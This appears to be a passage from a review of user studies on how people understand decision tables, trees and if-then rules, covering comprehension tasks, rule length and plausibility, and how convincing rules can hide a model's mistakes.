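*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared decision tables, binary trees, if-then rules and oblique rules. *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016) reports that the participants were business students who had never used any of these formats. Their three tasks were to classify a case, check whether a model agreed with a statement, and decide whether two models were equivalent. The researchers recorded accuracy, response time and the students' confidence in their answers.

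Decision tables did best. They were "single-hit" tables, in which each case matches exactly one column. A tree also gives each case exactly one path, so this property can't explain why tables did better than trees. The layout may have helped, since a table can show all the conditions on one feature in a single row.

Huysmans and colleagues also found that larger models made students' answers slower, less accurate and less confident, although the effect was weaker in parts of the study. Fürnkranz and colleagues point out that the study doesn't report how much the students knew about the models' subject, which could have affected this result.

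A study by Allahyari and Lavesson, also from 2011, suggests that such knowledge matters. They showed students pairs of models from several tree and rule learners and asked which was easier to understand. Piltaver and colleagues report that the 50 students (100 according to Fürnkranz and colleagues) found trees more comprehensible than rules. The students considered larger models more comprehensible when the data were about labour contracts, a subject they were expected to know, but preferred smaller ones when the data were about contact lenses, which they knew less about. The study recorded only their opinions and didn't test whether they could use the models they preferred.

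*The Comprehension of Knowledge Bases as a Factor of Effectiveness*, a Slovenian study, also found that trees were easier to understand. It compared four ways of presenting the knowledge in DEX, a program for building expert systems: tables of rules, decision trees, three-dimensional graphs and a weight for each criterion. Trees scored markedly better than the other ways of showing DEX's logical rules on seven-point scales for comprehensibility, clarity and difficulty. Huysmans and colleagues found that tables beat trees, but the two studies used different tables and tasks, so neither result shows that one format is better in general.

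If-then rules can form an unordered set or an ordered decision list. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues argued in 2016 that unordered sets are easier to interpret because a reader can take each rule on its own. In their user study, people answered questions about unordered sets faster and more accurately than those about decision lists. However, different learning algorithms produced the sets and lists, so the order of the rules may not be the only reason.

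None of these experiments included m-of-n rules or fuzzy rules. People would probably find one m-of-n rule easier to use than 126 if-then rules, but this wasn't tested, and there is no evidence here about how one m-of-n rule would compare with three if-then rules. The experiments also didn't test the claim that fuzzy words are easier to understand than exact cut-offs. In a fair test of that claim, people would predict the class of borderline cases.

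### How people use a tree

The most detailed evidence concerns decision trees alone. Piltaver and colleagues gave an online survey of 98 questions to computer scientists and students in Slovenia and Croatia. The trees classified animals as mammals, birds, fish and so on, so that everyone would know the subject, and had between 3 and 11 leaves. Sixty-nine people did the first task and 52 finished the survey. Four of the tasks had right and wrong answers:

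| Task | What people had to do | Correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Find the class of an animal | 97.6% | 17.8 s |
| Explain | Say which features must change, stay the same or are irrelevant for the animal to get another class | 87.7% | 27.3 s |
| Validate | Check whether the tree agrees with a statement about animals | 96.0% | 15.9 s |
| Discover | Find an unusual property within a class, such as being flightless for birds | 72.8% | 25.9 s |

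With the same format, people therefore made almost no errors for one purpose but got more than a quarter of answers wrong for another. The "explain" task is close to asking for a contrastive explanation. A computer can easily find these in a tree, but people got about one in eight wrong. Some of the extra time was due to the survey form, which required more clicks for deeper questions.

Experience made the most difference on the hardest task, "discover", where data-mining experts answered 89% of the questions correctly and students 64%. The two groups did equally well on "validate". Piltaver and colleagues conclude that surveys of students alone could be biased, which is a reason for caution about the experiments by Huysmans and colleagues and by Allahyari and Lavesson.

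Participants also rated how comprehensible each of 11 trees was. The average ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves and 0.57 with the depth of the tree. This supports using the number of leaves to compare trees, at least small ones, but not comparing the number of leaves in a tree with the number of rules in a list.

The time people took to answer a question depended less on the number of leaves than on what Piltaver and colleagues call question depth, which is the depth of the deepest leaf needed for the answer. In the "classify" task, greater question depth significantly increased response time in 13 of 18 comparisons. A large tree can therefore be quick to use for a case that reaches a leaf near the root, and Piltaver and colleagues recommend putting the most common cases there. The total number of leaves mattered more in the "discover" task, where people had to look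 through the whole tree.

People took longer to check statements that contained a "not" and made more mistakes. Negation had a stronger effect than question depth, the number of leaves or the number of branches at each test. It could also make rules harder to understand, since if-then rules taken from a tree have extra conditions such as "no cough", and every "otherwise" in a decision list implies a negation. But the experiment tested negative statements about trees, so the effect on rules is a guess.

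How a tree looks on the screen also matters. In one task, participants compared two versions of a tree on a scale from −3 to 3, where 3 meant that one version was much more comprehensible. The average preferences were:

- 2.31 for a coloured diagram over a plain-text version of the same tree
- 1.92 for a tree with 4 leaves over one with 10
- 1.54 for meaningful names over meaningless ones

Drawing the tree well thus made more difference to these ratings than removing six of its ten leaves. A study that compares a coloured tree with a printed list of rules would test the drawing as well as the format. Individual tastes also vary. When participants compared a tree with two branches at each test and a shallower one with three, most had a clear preference, but they were evenly split between the two.

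### Learning "and", "or" and "enough of these"

Psychologists have studied how easily people learn such concepts from examples. Jerome Bruner and colleagues reported in 1956 that "or" concepts are harder to learn than "and" concepts. In a well-known experiment from 1961, Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins used eight objects that differed in shape, size and colour, and had people learn which four belonged to a class. The order of difficulty for four of their concepts, from easiest to hardest, was:

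1. One feature decides the class, as in "black".
2. Exactly one of two features is present.
3. At least two of three features are present.
4. An odd number of the three features are present.

The shortest DNFs for these concepts have 1, 4, 6 and 12 conditions, so the order of difficulty matches the measure that Odense and d'Avila Garcez use. Counting the conditions listed in an m-of-n rule would rank "at least two of three" as easier than "exactly one of two", but people found it harder. In later experiments, which of these two was harder depended on whether the instructions encouraged people to look for a rule.

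These experiments don't show that m-of-n rules are hard to read, because participants had to work out the concept for themselves, whereas someone who reads "at least 2 of (fever, cough, fatigue)" is given it. The result is more relevant to someone reading a list of if-then rules, who would have to notice that the rules together amount to a count.

### Why a longer rule can be more convincing

Fürnkranz and colleagues tested whether people find shorter rules more plausible. They generated 158 pairs of if-then rules, each with a short rule and a longer one that covered about as many examples. One pair about mushrooms had a rule with a single condition, on odour, and a rule with four conditions, on the gills, stalk, ring and spore print. Paid online workers in the United States, Britain and Canada chose the rule they found more plausible and said whether their preference was weak or strong.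 The topics were familiar enough for participants to understand the rules, but the researchers did not expect them to know whether the rules were true.

The table shows the correlation between rule length and preference, measured by Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to 1. A positive value means that people preferred longer rules.

| Subject | Pairs | Judgments | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents by country | 80 | 408 | 0.05 |
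| Quality of life in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 |
| Film ratings | 32 | 160 | −0.01 |
| Poisonous and edible mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 |

Only the results for cities and mushrooms are statistically significant. People showed no sign of preferring short rules on any of the four subjects, but the evidence that they prefer long ones is weaker, especially for mushrooms. The analysis treats the 250 judgments as separate data points, but they concern only ten pairs of rules, so a few unusual pairs could have produced the result.

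One possible explanation is that people misread "and". "He invited friends and colleagues" can include guests who were only one or the other. Someone who reads a rule this way would think each added condition makes it cover more cases, when it makes the rule cover the same number or fewer.

To test this, Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the experiment for cities and mushrooms with extra screening questions in which one rule had conditions that could not all hold at once, and participants had to prefer the other. The share of people who failed the entry quiz rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities, where the correlation fell to −0.03, but remained for mushrooms, at 0.28.

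The failure rates may matter more than the correlations, because they suggest that many people misunderstand "and", the word that every if-then rule with several conditions depends on. Anyone who reads "and" as "or" will also apply the rule to the wrong cases. This mistake is harder to make with the wording "at least 2 of", or with a tree, where the reader has to go through the tests one at a time. Fürnkranz and colleagues suggest that people may prefer trees for this reason, but they did not test this.

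They also relate their results to the conjunction fallacy, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated with a description of a woman called Linda, a former philosophy student concerned with social justice. In the original study, 85% of people thought Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Adding a condition to a rule can't increase the number of cases it covers, but it can increase the share of those cases that the rule gets right, so preferring a longer rule is a mistake only when that rule is no more accurate. Most of the pairs in the experiment had nearly equal accuracy.

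When participants could see how accurate the rules were, they considered the accuracy but ignored how many examples it was based on. In one pair of film rules, one rule was right for 518 of 995 films (52%) and the other for 29 of 55 (53%). Across the film pairs, preference correlated with the percentage (0.24) but not significantly with the number of films. Readers would probably treat fidelity the same way, trusting a rule that matched the model on 19 of 20 inputs as much as one that matched it on 1,900 of 2,000.

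The content of a rule also affects whether people accept it. In an earlier experiment on quality of life in cities, people gave high ratings to "if the city has hosted the Summer Olympics, then high" and low ratings to a rule that predicted low quality of life for cities where nobody had made a record and the average January temperature was at most 16 °C. Both are if-then rules that anyone could apply, so the format can't explain the difference in ratings.

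### Convincing rules and mistaken models

Experts can prefer longer explanations too. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a 1993 study by Igor Kononenko in which doctors rejected a decision tree's rules as too short and preferred explanations from a naive Bayes classifier, which gave every feature a weight for or against the diagnosis. A short rule is enough to identify the class, but it may leave out most of what a doctor knows about the disease. For example, "If it has a trunk, it is an elephant" distinguishes elephants from other animals but leaves out their size, skin and tusks.

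Removing superfluous conditions from a rule gives a more exact account of why the model made its decision, but it may make the rule less convincing. Leaving them in can make it look as if the model used evidence that had no effect. One solution is to show the extra facts separately. Dragan Gamberger and Nada Lavrač did this in 2003 with "supporting factors", features that are not part of the rule but differ clearly between the classes. Medical experts found the rules more plausible with these factors.

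None of the experiments asked people to find a trained model's mistakes, which is one of the main reasons for extracting rules. The "validate" task comes closest, because people had to compare a tree with a statement about animals. But they were given the statement to check, and the tree did not imitate a separate model. A person looking for errors has to decide which rule is suspicious and then test whether the model actually follows it.

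The plausibility of a rule is a poor guide to how well it helps people notice a model's faults. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia from a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on its images. The rule "if the mark is present, then pneumonia" looks obviously wrong. If the extracted rule also includes fever and cough, because most patients from that hospital have them, it looks medically sensible and a doctor may accept it. People could rate the longer rule as more plausible even though it makes the fault harder to notice.
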